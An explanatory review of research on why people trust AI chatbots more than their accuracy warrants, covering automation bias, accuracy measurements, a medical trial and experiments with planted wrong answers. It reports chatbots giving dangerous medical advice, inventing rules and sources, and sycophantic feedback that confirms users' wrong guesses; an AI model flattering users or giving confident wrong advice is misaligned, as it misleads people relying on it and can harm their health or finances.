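# Trusting AI systems beyond their demonstrated reliability: children, professionals and the general public

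## What it means to trust an AI system more than its reliability warrants

People often accept a conversational AI system's answers more readily than its record of accuracy justifies. Researchers call this attitude overtrust. The systems are mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which run on large language models (LLMs), programs that are trained on text and produce answers in ordinary language. The psychologists and computer scientists who study overtrust took most of their vocabulary from older research on pilots and other operators of automatic machinery.

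A Florida pastor's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, illustrates what can follow from a wrong answer. *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, by Yarza Navarro-Schär, summarises his side of the dispute. He alleges that over several weeks ChatGPT repeatedly classed his symptoms as harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor. By his account, he stayed at home although the people around him urged him to go to hospital, and on 13 July 2025 he entered intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the lungs.

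It helps to distinguish trust, reliance and reliability in this story. Trust is an attitude. If the complaint is right, the pastor believed that ChatGPT's answers would serve him well. Reliance is an action, which in his case was staying at home. Reliability is a property of a system on a particular kind of task, here how often ChatGPT gives sound advice to someone with symptoms like his. Demonstrated reliability is whatever part of that somebody has measured, under conditions they can state.

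Yarza Navarro-Schär offers the case as an example of overtrust, which goes slightly further than a single bad outcome allows. Someone who follows a wrong answer has overrelied, by definition, but whether he also trusted too much depends on how often such answers are right. The better reason to call this overtrust is that he gave the chatbot's answers more weight than contrary advice from his family and friends, on a matter where waiting was dangerous.

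### Attitude and behaviour

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews psychological research and reports that one of the most common definitions treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Some philosophers think people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair, because trust involves expecting goodwill or a sense of obligation from the other party, and a chatbot has neither. Everett and colleagues reply that whether people treat AI systems as something to trust is a separate question, and that they evidently do. In one experiment, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

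The distinction between attitude and behaviour matters more for reading the evidence, because people may rely on an AI system either less or more than their stated trust suggests. Plenty of people report trusting a system and then don't use it. Everett and colleagues also point to emerging evidence from a cross-cultural study in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet shifted their judgements about equally after advice from either. We can therefore infer little about what people do with a chatbot's answer from a survey in which they say they are wary of chatbots.

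Trust is only one reason people rely on an AI system. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists others, including the wish to save time and reduce workload. A tired employee, for example, may paste in an answer she half doubts. The paper therefore treats overreliance as behaviour, which covers both adopting a wrong output and handing over a decision the person should have kept.

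### From cockpits to chatbots

The engineering psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley set out the basic terms in a 1997 paper, *Humans and Automation*. Use is the ordinary switching of automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, by failing to monitor it or by leaving it on in situations it isn't suited to. Disuse is ignoring or switching off automation that would have helped. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a job without regard for the people who must work with the result. Misuse and disuse correspond to what AI researchers now call overreliance and underreliance.

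John Lee and Katrina See added the idea of calibration in *Trust in Automation* (2004). Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They also say that trust has poor resolution when it barely changes between a mediocre machine and an excellent one, and lacks specificity when an operator trusts every component or function of a system equally. Specificity matters a good deal for chatbots, because people type questions about French verbs and about chest pain into the same text box.

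Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. The first tendency leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. In a 1998 simulator study, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots a false engine-fire alert, and every pilot who responded to it shut the engine down. The same pilots had said in interviews that they would never do so on such an alert alone, and would only reduce the power to idle. The second tendency leads to errors of omission. In 2005, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman studied experienced air-traffic controllers using a device that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the device missed a conflict late in the simulation, far fewer controllers spotted it than when they had worked without the device.

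Trusting a chatbot too much can lead to errors of commission, such as taking a wrong dose that it gave, and errors of omission, such as never learning about a pension deadline because a sound-looking answer left it out. The error of omission is probably harder to catch, because nothing on the screen is false.

Experiments have found that people sometimes avoid algorithms and sometimes favour them. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let participants bet on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, became less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants moved their estimates further towards numerical advice when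 they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from people. The effect weakened when participants weighed the algorithm against their own judgement, and among professional forecasters, who discounted the advice, which made them less accurate.

The two results are more compatible than their titles suggest. Dietvorst's participants turned away from the algorithm after seeing it make errors, while Logg's received no feedback on its performance. If that difference explains the contrast, chatbot users are usually closer to Logg's participants, because no one gives them the correct answer afterwards. But both teams studied simple numerical predictions, so applying their findings to conversational systems requires some extrapolation.

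### Two error rates

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice that a person follows, and the underreliance rate is the share of right advice that the person rejects. The two rates have different denominators, so neither can be inferred from the other.

Suppose an assistant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and its user would get 50 right alone. If the user accepts every answer, the score is 90, but the user also follows all ten errors, an overreliance rate of 100%. A more careful user accepts the 90 right answers, rejects five of the ten wrong ones and gets half of those five right alone, for an expected score of 92.5. The table also includes a user who is less accurate in choosing which answers to reject and one who ignores the assistant.

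| What the user does | Overreliance | Underreliance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90 |
| Rejects 5 wrong answers | 5 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 92.5 |
| Rejects 5 wrong answers and 10 right ones | 5 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 87.5 |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 50 |

The user who accepts everything has the worst possible overreliance rate and still gains 40 points over working alone. High overreliance can therefore coexist with a large overall benefit, which an experiment misses if it reports only what people did with the wrong answers. The third row shows the harm of clumsy scepticism, since this user catches as many errors as the careful user but does worse overall than the user who accepts everything.

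In general, write *a* for the assistant's accuracy, *o* for the overreliance rate, *u* for the underreliance rate and *s* for the user's accuracy on the questions where he or she rejects the assistant's answer. The expected score is then

*a*(1 − *u*) + *s*[*au* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)].

The first term counts the right answers that the user accepts, and the second counts the right answers that the user reaches after rejecting the assistant's, whether or not the rejection was justified. Rejecting answers therefore raises the score only if the share of rejected answers that were wrong exceeds 1 − *s*. For the user in the example, this threshold is one half. Only one answer in ten is wrong, so rejecting answers at random would lower the score a lot, and the user needs some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. For a user as accurate as the assistant, the threshold is one in ten, and rejecting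 answers at random would not lower the score.

The arithmetic counts all questions equally, though some matter more than others. A score of 90 is not very reassuring if one of the ten errors is advice to stay at home with a blood clot. The arithmetic also assumes that people working alone do as well on the questions the assistant gets wrong as on the others, which is doubtful if the assistant fails on the hard questions.

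It is also hard to tell when someone has followed advice, because a person who gives the same wrong answer as the assistant might have given it anyway. In the example, the user who accepted all ten errors would have missed about five of those questions unaided, so the errors lowered the score by about five points, not ten. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two measures that address this by asking for the person's own answer first. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the machine's. The weight of advice, used for numerical estimates, is how far a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between their first guess and the advice. Someone who first guesses 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of 15/20, or 0.75. Both measures work less well for a page of chatbot prose, which may be half right.

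### How reliable is a chatbot?

Calibrating trust also requires a figure for the system's reliability. Unlike a cockpit alarm, which does one job, a chatbot has no single figure, because its accuracy depends on the question and on how strictly the answer is graded. Measurements from 2025 and 2026, all of natural rather than planted errors, show this variation.

Saturn, a British firm that supplies AI software to financial advisers, asked 18 models 121 questions about money, five times each. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that the 17 models that were current at the time passed 43% of the time. They passed 54% on the easiest questions, which required no calculation, and 12% on hard ones involving several interacting tax rules. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning on, passed 61% overall. Free models failed 63% of the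 time and paid ones 49%.

Those numbers look very bad, largely because the marking was strict. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, and more than half of the failures left something out. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or three or four in every hundred answers. Saturn's customers are human advisers, so the firm has some interest in a harsh result. Still, an omitted deadline can cost a saver money, and Randall notes that the wrong answers had the same fluent, authoritative tone as the right ones.

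Chatbots are much more accurate on recent news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) covers 12,600 answers to fresh questions over 14 days, and 88.1% were correct. Under conditions the paper describes as favourable, a user of Gemini 3 Flash would meet an error about once in 22 questions, and a user of GPT-5 about once in seven. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, scored similarly when the AI firm Oumi tested them for the *New York Times* on 4,326 short factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 91% of the answers were correct in February 2026, when the summaries used Gemini 3. Google objected that the study had "serious holes".

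Oumi also checked whether the linked sources supported the answers, and for 56% of the correct answers they did not, The Decoder reports. The company's own account of the study therefore has a very different headline, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026). *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union, 2025), a study by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, similarly produced two figures that could each be reported as the error rate. Journalists assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Almost half had at least one significant issue, and 20% had major factual errors, according to the German broadcaster DW.

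Averages also don't show where the errors occur. The Open Data Institute, a British research body, tested 11 models on more than 22,000 questions about UK government services and found high variance, with "long tails" of poor answers. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Many answers were reliable, but others gave outdated facts as current or applied one UK nation's rules to all four. In a handful of cases, a model's answer to the same question changed materially over the ten weeks. A user who checked one answer and found it correct could not assume that the chatbot would answer other questions correctly, or the same question correctly later.

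Trust can also become outdated as new models replace old ones. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows at least one major error in 20.6% of answers from GPT-4o, 11.6% from gpt-5-main and 4.8% from gpt-5-thinking. Progress was not entirely steady, since o3, a reasoning model released between GPT-4o and the GPT-5 models, had a rate of 22.0%. In September, OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations that users had flagged as wrong, but cautioned that these cases are much harder than ordinary traffic. Someone who still judges ChatGPT by its performance in 2024 would now trust it too little on many questions. Someone who moves from a paid model to a weaker free one can trust the new model too much.

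### The same models, alone and in use

Even a sound measurement of a model may not describe the results its users get. The clearest evidence comes from a randomised trial at Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written medical scenarios. Participants chose a course of action on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. One group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The other three groups each used a different LLM: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so all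 three models are now old. The researchers did not plant errors in the models' answers.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models' answers included at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. Participants without an LLM chose the right action about as often as those with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

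The transcripts show why accuracy fell. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. Users often left out symptoms: in 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also reacted unpredictably to small differences in wording. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

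The second loss came between the conversation and the participant's own answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose among the suggestions hardly better than chance would have. Scoring explains some of the drop, since one match anywhere in a list earned full credit and the participants' lists were shorter. But participants also left a good deal of correct advice unused, which is underreliance, so the trial doesn't prove that the public believes whatever a chatbot produces. It does show that the 94.9% figure didn't measure the reliability of the conversations people had with the models, and that anyone who set their trust by it would have overtrusted those conversations.

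The usual tests would not have revealed the problem. The models typically passed on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases they scored above 80% on those questions while people using them scored below 20%. Simulated participants, played by another LLM, did better than real people and predicted their results poorly. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether the people using them will also do better or the gap will widen.

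## Explanations of why trust outruns reliability

People also ignore correct advice, as the Oxford trial showed, so an explanation of overtrust can't assume that they believe everything they are told. Researchers have looked for the cause in how the text reads, habits people bring from talking to each other, errors that users never discover, and the effort that an instant answer saves. Others think much of the deference is sensible, and that users' only mistake is misjudging how often the system errs. These explanations could all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions, so experiments can in principle separate them.

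### Fluent text and ideas about machines

A reader who can't check a claim has to judge it by something else, and the style of the writing is always available. Style is a fair guide to what a human writer knows, because it is hard to explain pension taxation in clear, specific sentences that fit the reader's situation without knowing something about pensions. LLMs have weakened this connection between style and knowledge. They produce the same orderly paragraphs whether the figures are right or invented, so a reader who still judges by style will trust right and wrong answers about equally.

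Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite earlier experiments that fit this explanation. People found well-structured, fluent answers more trustworthy whether or not they were true. They also tended to trust answers with references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones, until they looked the references up. People judge each other in a similar way. Everett and colleagues note that we form impressions of a stranger's competence and character from very little information, often automatically, and that irrelevant features such as good looks can mislead us.

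Another cue is simply knowing that the source is a machine. In 2008 the media researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed the "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are precise and impartial, so their answers are probably accurate. In a 2019 experiment by Sundar and Jinyoung Kim, participants who held this belief strongly were more willing to give their credit-card details to an automated travel agent than to a human one. The heuristic also includes the belief that machines are rigid and have no feel for taste or emotion, so the same person may trust a machine's arithmetic but dismiss its advice about a friendship.

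The rule of thumb that machines are exact but tactless fits chatbots badly. Calculators earned their reputation for exactness, and chatbots benefit from it even though they produce answers quite differently and sometimes invent sources. The belief that machines lack tact may be just as outdated, and may lead people to underrate chatbots on tasks that call for it. Because the rule of thumb can explain both too much trust and too little, researchers can test it only if they first establish which tasks people think machines are good at.

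If readers judge answers by style, a change of wording should change their trust even when accuracy stays the same, especially among people who know little about the subject. If they rely on the machine heuristic, the label "AI" should raise their trust in an answer about compound interest and lower their trust in one about poetry. Both explanations would be wrong if trust followed measured accuracy and did not change when only the wording or the label changed.

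### Habits of conversation

People learned to judge testimony by dealing with other people, who normally vouch for what they assert and, if they are considerate, say when they are unsure. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that people apply such social habits to computers. In one experiment, participants rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if to spare its feelings. Everett and colleagues mention a more recent finding that people in virtual reality conform to the moral judgements of AI avatars much as they do to those of a group of humans.

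On this view, someone who reads "I would wait a few days" takes it as the opinion of an adviser who has considered her case, and she assumes the adviser would have warned her if the symptoms were worrying. Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to a machine, thus leads her to treat the absence of a warning as evidence that the symptoms are not worrying, which may be why the omission is so easy to overlook. Children, who are still working out which things have minds, may respond differently from adults.

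If people overtrust AI because they respond to it as they would to a person, the same words should carry less weight when they appear without an apparent speaker, such as in a table. One set of experiments suggests that these social habits are not necessary for overreliance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. In most of the experiments, the AI advice was a brief, pre-recorded answer from the model Step 3.5 Flash, shown without the model's name or any conversation. The errors were the model's own, on questions the researchers chose because it nearly always got them wrong. Participants still relied heavily on the answers, although little in the presentation resembled a person. A friendlier presentation might have increased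 the effect.

### Is it trust or only reliance?

Philosophers who think people can only rely on machines, not trust them, would say it is a mistake to treat chatbots as speakers who vouch for what they say. Their argument goes back to Annette Baier's essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which holds that to trust someone is to depend on their good will, and so to accept that they could harm you. When things go wrong, a person who trusted can feel betrayed, while a person who only relied is disappointed. Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed.

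On Baier's account, a chatbot could likewise only disappoint its users. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called the notion of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that trust requires emotions and responsibility for one's actions, which AI systems lack, and that trust is properly placed in the people and companies behind them.

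In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen argues that to trust something is to depend on it and no longer ask whether it will do its job. Climbers trust their ropes this way, and most people trust their own memory. The attitude is useful because nobody could get through a day while questioning everything, but it leaves people exposed when what they trust is unreliable. The account fits chatbots fairly well, because overtrusting a chatbot largely consists of no longer questioning it.

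The dispute barely affects how overtrust is measured, but it matters for what counts as a good reason to depend on a chatbot. Good will partly makes up for a missing track record, because a well-meaning friend who knows cars but not medicine will usually say so when asked about chest pain. A chatbot may also warn users about the limits of its knowledge, but only testing can establish how dependably it does. Someone who accepts Baier's distinction should therefore be slow to extend confidence in a chatbot from one task to another.

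Blame is also at stake. Everett and colleagues describe a worry that talk of trustworthy AI shifts responsibility from developers to their products, which some critics call "agency laundering". They also report that people in a simulated drone strike felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI system assisted them. If the pastor's allegations in the Florida lawsuit are true, he could say on Baier's account that OpenAI betrayed him, but not that ChatGPT did. On Nguyen's account, he could feel betrayed by ChatGPT itself, though a tool still can't be held accountable for what happened.

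### Errors that nobody notices

Chatbot users often don't find out that an answer was wrong, whereas drivers find out about a bad mechanic when the car breaks down again. Users tend to ask about things they don't know, so a wrong answer looks like any other, and they may never discover the error unless something later depends on the answer.

Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time on some type of question and a user notices one error in five. She will think the error rate is 2%. Asking a thousand questions will make her more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

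Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used LLMs, 68% said they had come across hallucinations, plausible statements that are false, while 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. One unsure respondent wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." Some of the 18% may also have come across hallucinations without noticing them.

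The survey also gave participants some feedback by showing them an example of a hallucination. A few who had not known about the problem seem to have lost trust immediately, as this explanation predicts, and one wrote of now feeling insecure about every past answer from AI. But 49% of participants said that hallucinations had not changed their trust. Some of them may have expected errors all along, while for others, learning about errors was evidently not enough to reduce their trust.

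Feedback from a system that tends to agree with its user can also mislead. In the experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to work out a hidden rule, which was "even numbers". Some received AI feedback that only confirmed their current guess. Among those who never found the rule, confirming feedback raised confidence by 10.5 points over three rounds, while feedback that contradicted the guess lowered it by 15.8. Across all participants in each condition, a GPT model without special instructions raised confidence by 5.4 points and the confirming version raised it by 9.5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

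Missing feedback is a better explanation of why overtrust persists than of why it begins, since a first-time user has no record of the system's performance to misread. It predicts that people who learn the correct answer after every decision will adjust their trust to the system's real error rate once they have seen enough answers to estimate it. If they still followed wrong answers at the same rate after hundreds of corrections, something other than missing feedback would have to be the cause.

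### Saved effort and System 3

Thinking takes effort, and psychologists have long described people as "cognitive misers" who avoid it when they can. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, build a theory of AI use on this idea. They begin with the distinction Daniel Kahneman made famous between System 1 thinking, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and deliberate. A standard illustration is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The intuitive System 1 answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but the total would then be $1.20. Working through the problem with System 2 gives the right answer, five cents.

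Tri-System Theory adds System 3, reasoning done by AI outside the brain, to the intuitive System 1 and the analytical System 2. By definition, System 3 is external, automated, data-driven and dynamic (it responds to its user in real time). Nave said in an interview that it is attractive because an LLM seems analytical, like System 2, but takes hardly any effort to use, like System 1 (The Capitol Forum, *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"*, 2026). Doubt about a first intuition normally triggers System 2, but a confident answer on the screen can settle the matter before any doubt arises.

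The theory allows for six routes to an answer.

| Route | What happens |
|---|---|
| Intuition | System 1 supplies the answer and no doubt arises |
| Deliberation | A doubt about the first answer brings in System 2 |
| Cognitive offloading | The person hands part of the work to System 3 and fits the result into his or her own reasoning |
| Cognitive surrender | After a brief look at the problem, the person adopts System 3's answer without checking it |
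| Autopilot | The question goes to System 3 before the person has thought about it at all |
| Mixed routes | For example, the person checks the AI's answer and then adopts it, or overrides it |

Most of the theory relies on the distinction between offloading and surrender. A shopper who works out a discount on a calculator has offloaded the multiplication, but she still knows what she is calculating and would notice if the sale price came out higher than the full price. A student who pastes a whole problem into a chatbot and copies out the result has surrendered, and has nothing to compare the result with. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses surrender across a whole population to explain a decline in what students retained from maths problems after generative AI arrived. The paper contrasts generative AI with calculators and spreadsheets. Its interpretation is plausible, but data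 on study time do not measure what the students were thinking, and plain copying would also reduce both study time and learning.

Shaw and Nave's own measure has a similar limitation. They planted wrong answers in a GPT-4o assistant and looked at the cases in which a participant consulted it and received one. They counted following the wrong answer as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading, even though participants who did the latter had done the work themselves. Someone who checked carefully but missed the mistake also counts as having surrendered. So does someone who had settled on ten cents before the assistant agreed, because the planted answers were the intuitive ones. Accuracy fell below that of participants without AI, which shows that wrong answers changed people's responses but not that people stopped deliberating.

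The theory predicts more surrender under time pressure and among people who trust AI, and less among people who enjoy thinking or have a reason to be careful. The results broadly match, but most other explanations of overtrust make the same predictions. A sharper test would compare how long and how closely people study wrong answers before adopting or rejecting them. If those who adopted the answers had studied them just as thoroughly as those who rejected them, saved effort would be the wrong explanation.

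### Criticism of the theory

Jim Shimabukuro, who edits the online *ETC Journal* and wrote his critique with Claude's help, praises the experiments but finds the theory underdeveloped. Shaw and Nave write that surrender occurs when answers are fast, fluent and seemingly authoritative. Shimabukuro objects that this describes the circumstances without identifying a mechanism, since readers might be taking fluency for truth, deferring to authority, or both. He also finds no prediction in the theory that differs from those of automation bias, and he points out that the experiments test only two of the six routes. They could hardly have tested the autopilot route, because the puzzles are designed to trigger an intuition immediately.

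Shaw and Nave cite the "extended mind", the 1998 proposal by Andy Clark and David Chalmers that notebooks and other external aids can be part of a person's thinking, and present their own theory as an extension of it. Shimabukuro is wrong to say they never engage with it. How much they add is still a fair question, because others have proposed similar ideas. The glossary in *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as part of the self, lists their System 3 alongside the extended mind, distributed cognition and "System 0", an earlier proposal about thinking with AI.

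A deeper problem lies in the theory's foundation, the two-system approach to thinking. In a commentary on another version of that approach, Sherman and Klein (2023) argue that it constrains models of thinking unnecessarily, and that attempts to accommodate the constraints raise doubts about whether it is economical or can be proved wrong. They conclude that researchers must test which features a mental process has instead of assuming that the features come in two bundles. Shaw and Nave concede that the two-system division is simple and has its critics. Adding a third system makes the problem worse, because it provides more ways to explain any result after the fact.

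Shaw and Nave did try to test whether people defer to AI only because they think it is accurate. They reasoned that, if so, immediate feedback on each answer should weaken the deference. In their third experiment, feedback combined with payment for correct answers roughly doubled the rate at which participants rejected wrong advice, though participants still followed it more often than not. Shaw and Nave take the remaining deference as evidence of surrender. But each participant saw only seven puzzles, too few to learn much about the assistant's error rate, and the design can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the money.

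The closest thing to a reply addresses a different criticism, that the theory portrays AI users as fools. Osmani's *Cognitive Surrender*, an essay about programming with AI, quotes Shaw as saying that using AI is not irrational and that the key issue is calibration. The original paper likewise states that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice. This is reasonable, but it means the theory must also explain when surrender is not the best choice.

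### When deferring makes sense

Economic reasoning supplies such an account. Checking an answer costs time, and it pays only if the answer might be wrong and the error would matter. Assuming that a check always catches the error, the rule is to check when

chance of error × loss from an error > cost of checking.

Suppose an error would waste 50 minutes of work and a check takes three minutes. The check is worth making only if the chance of error is above 6%. At 2%, the expected loss from skipping it is 1 minute, which is less time than the check takes, while at 20% the expected loss is 10 minutes.

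*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule for imperfect checks in chains of AI programs, and the same idea applies to people. The benefit of a check is the expected loss multiplied by the share of errors the check would catch. If the three-minute check catches 60% of errors, the break-even error rate rises from 6% to 10%. The paper's formula also allows for new mistakes afterward, which can cancel the check's benefit, as when a patient confirms the right dose but then misreads the label.

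Under this rule, users should check an answer even when the risk of error is tiny if the possible loss is very large. One chance in a thousand of losing 1,000 hours is an expected loss of an hour, which easily justifies a phone call to a doctor. Users seem to roughly understand this. One participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but lowered the figure to 70–80% when the answer had to be right. About 11% of participants described adjusting their trust to the situation.

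On this account, a person who checks nothing may be reasoning correctly from a wrong estimate of the error rate. For example, the user who notices one error in five believes her chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, when the real rate is 10%. With 50 minutes at stake, her expected loss is 5 minutes, so she should make the three-minute check. She puts the loss at 1 minute and skips it. Her overtrust comes from the mistaken estimate, and applying the rule more diligently would not correct it. The estimate also has to be for the particular task. In the interview with The Capitol Forum, Shaw described how someone who sees AI do well at coding may come to rely on it for mental-health questions, without knowing that its accuracy there is very different.

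*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) uses the same weighing of effort against benefit to explain why, in earlier research, AI systems that explained their answers often failed to reduce overreliance. If reading the explanation is as much work as doing the task, people have no reason to read it. The paper predicts that explanations will help where they make checking easier. The rational deference account would be wrong if people ignored large changes in the effort of checking or in the loss from an error.

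Marcoccia and colleagues tried to rule out sensible delegation as an explanation for reliance on AI. They write that following AI is usually sensible, so they chose film questions that it would nearly always get wrong. The argument doesn't quite work, because participants couldn't have known that the questions were chosen for this reason. Whether relying on the AI was rational depends on what they could reasonably believe, and someone used to mostly correct answers had little reason to expect a run of wrong ones.

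The results of one experiment fit fairly well with the explanation that people overestimate their chance of being right. Some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so answering paid off on average only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. Those with access to AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100 and almost always answered. If their confidence is read as a rough probability, answering was the right choice given what they believed, but they were correct 17% of the time. However, people without AI still answered about four questions in five despite an average confidence of 37.7, so neither group was following the payoffs very closely.

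Payment also made people ask for the AI's advice slightly less often, 4.93 times in six questions compared with 5.44. Both rational deference and saved effort predict this, and Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether trust, fluency or the ease of committing to a ready answer caused the main effect. Asking people before each decision how likely they think the answer is to be wrong would help tell the two explanations apart. If they give a realistic figure and still skip a quick check that is clearly worth making, they are saving effort even though it leaves them worse off. If their figure is far too low and they check only as much as it warrants, they need better information about the system's errors more than encouragement to think harder.

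## Experiments that give adults wrong answers

Researchers studying how people respond to wrong advice need many examples of it, but good models make too few mistakes on most tasks. In 2026, three teams used different methods to produce wrong answers. Shaw and Nave gave GPT-4o hidden instructions to answer about half of a set of puzzles wrongly. Marcoccia and colleagues asked film questions that a weaker model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong by itself. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, told GPT-4.5 and later GPT-5 which answer to argue for, and allowed the models to lie. All three studies measure what people do when a chatbot is wrong, not how often current chatbots make mistakes.

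### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Psychologists use the Cognitive Reflection Test to see whether people question an answer that comes to mind quickly. In one of its puzzles, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48. When did it cover half the lake? Many people think of day 24, but the answer is day 47.

Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people seven puzzles adapted from this test and collected 9,593 responses. Most participants had a chat window with GPT-4o beside the puzzles and could use it as much as they liked, or not at all. The assistant gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle. Either way, it sounded confident and added a short explanation.

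The first of the three experiments tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Participants without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chat window solved 71.0% when the assistant had the right answer, about 25 points more, and 31.5% when it had the wrong one, about 14 points fewer. These averages include puzzles for which participants never opened the chat; they opened it for just over half. When they consulted the assistant, they followed right answers 92.7% of the time and wrong ones 79.8% of the time.

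The 79.8% includes people who would have been wrong anyway. Participants rejected the wrong answers only 20.2% of the time, so they solved at most 20.2% of those puzzles. If they would otherwise have matched the 45.8% solved by the group without AI, the wrong advice led to about 26 fewer correct answers per 100 puzzles, a third of the roughly 80 wrong answers they followed. The loss was smaller if the people who opened the chat were weaker at puzzles to begin with.

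Participants with AI also rated their confidence higher, averaging 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for those without it. Confidence did not fall reliably when the assistant gave more wrong answers. Nobody told the participants which answers were wrong, so this result fits the idea that overtrust persists because errors go unnoticed.

In the second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit did not make participants rely more on AI, though it should have if people follow AI to save effort. Participants with the limit opened the chat for 49.9% of the puzzles, compared with 53.9% for those without it, and the two groups followed wrong answers about equally often (72.3% and 74.6%). The limit did hurt people's own reasoning, lowering accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. It also made a rejected answer harder to replace with the correct one. Across the three experiments, participants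 who received a wrong answer rejected it and solved the puzzle themselves 19.7% of the time, but only 6.2% under time pressure.

In the same experiment, when the assistant's answers were right, participants who used the chat at least twice solved 71.3% of puzzles under time pressure, more than double the rate without AI.

Personality differences support the effort explanation somewhat better. People who enjoyed effortful thinking more, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were more likely to correct a wrong answer rather than adopt it. So were people who scored higher on a short intelligence test. But with each additional standard deviation of trust in AI, the odds of adopting a wrong answer rather than correcting it were 4.4 times as high. In the laboratory experiment, however, people who enjoyed effortful thinking mainly opened the chat less often. Once they had opened it, they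 followed it about as often as anyone else.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues let participants decline to answer, which those experiments did not allow. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked the same six questions about films and counted how often participants wrote "I don't know", left the box blank or typed something meaningless.

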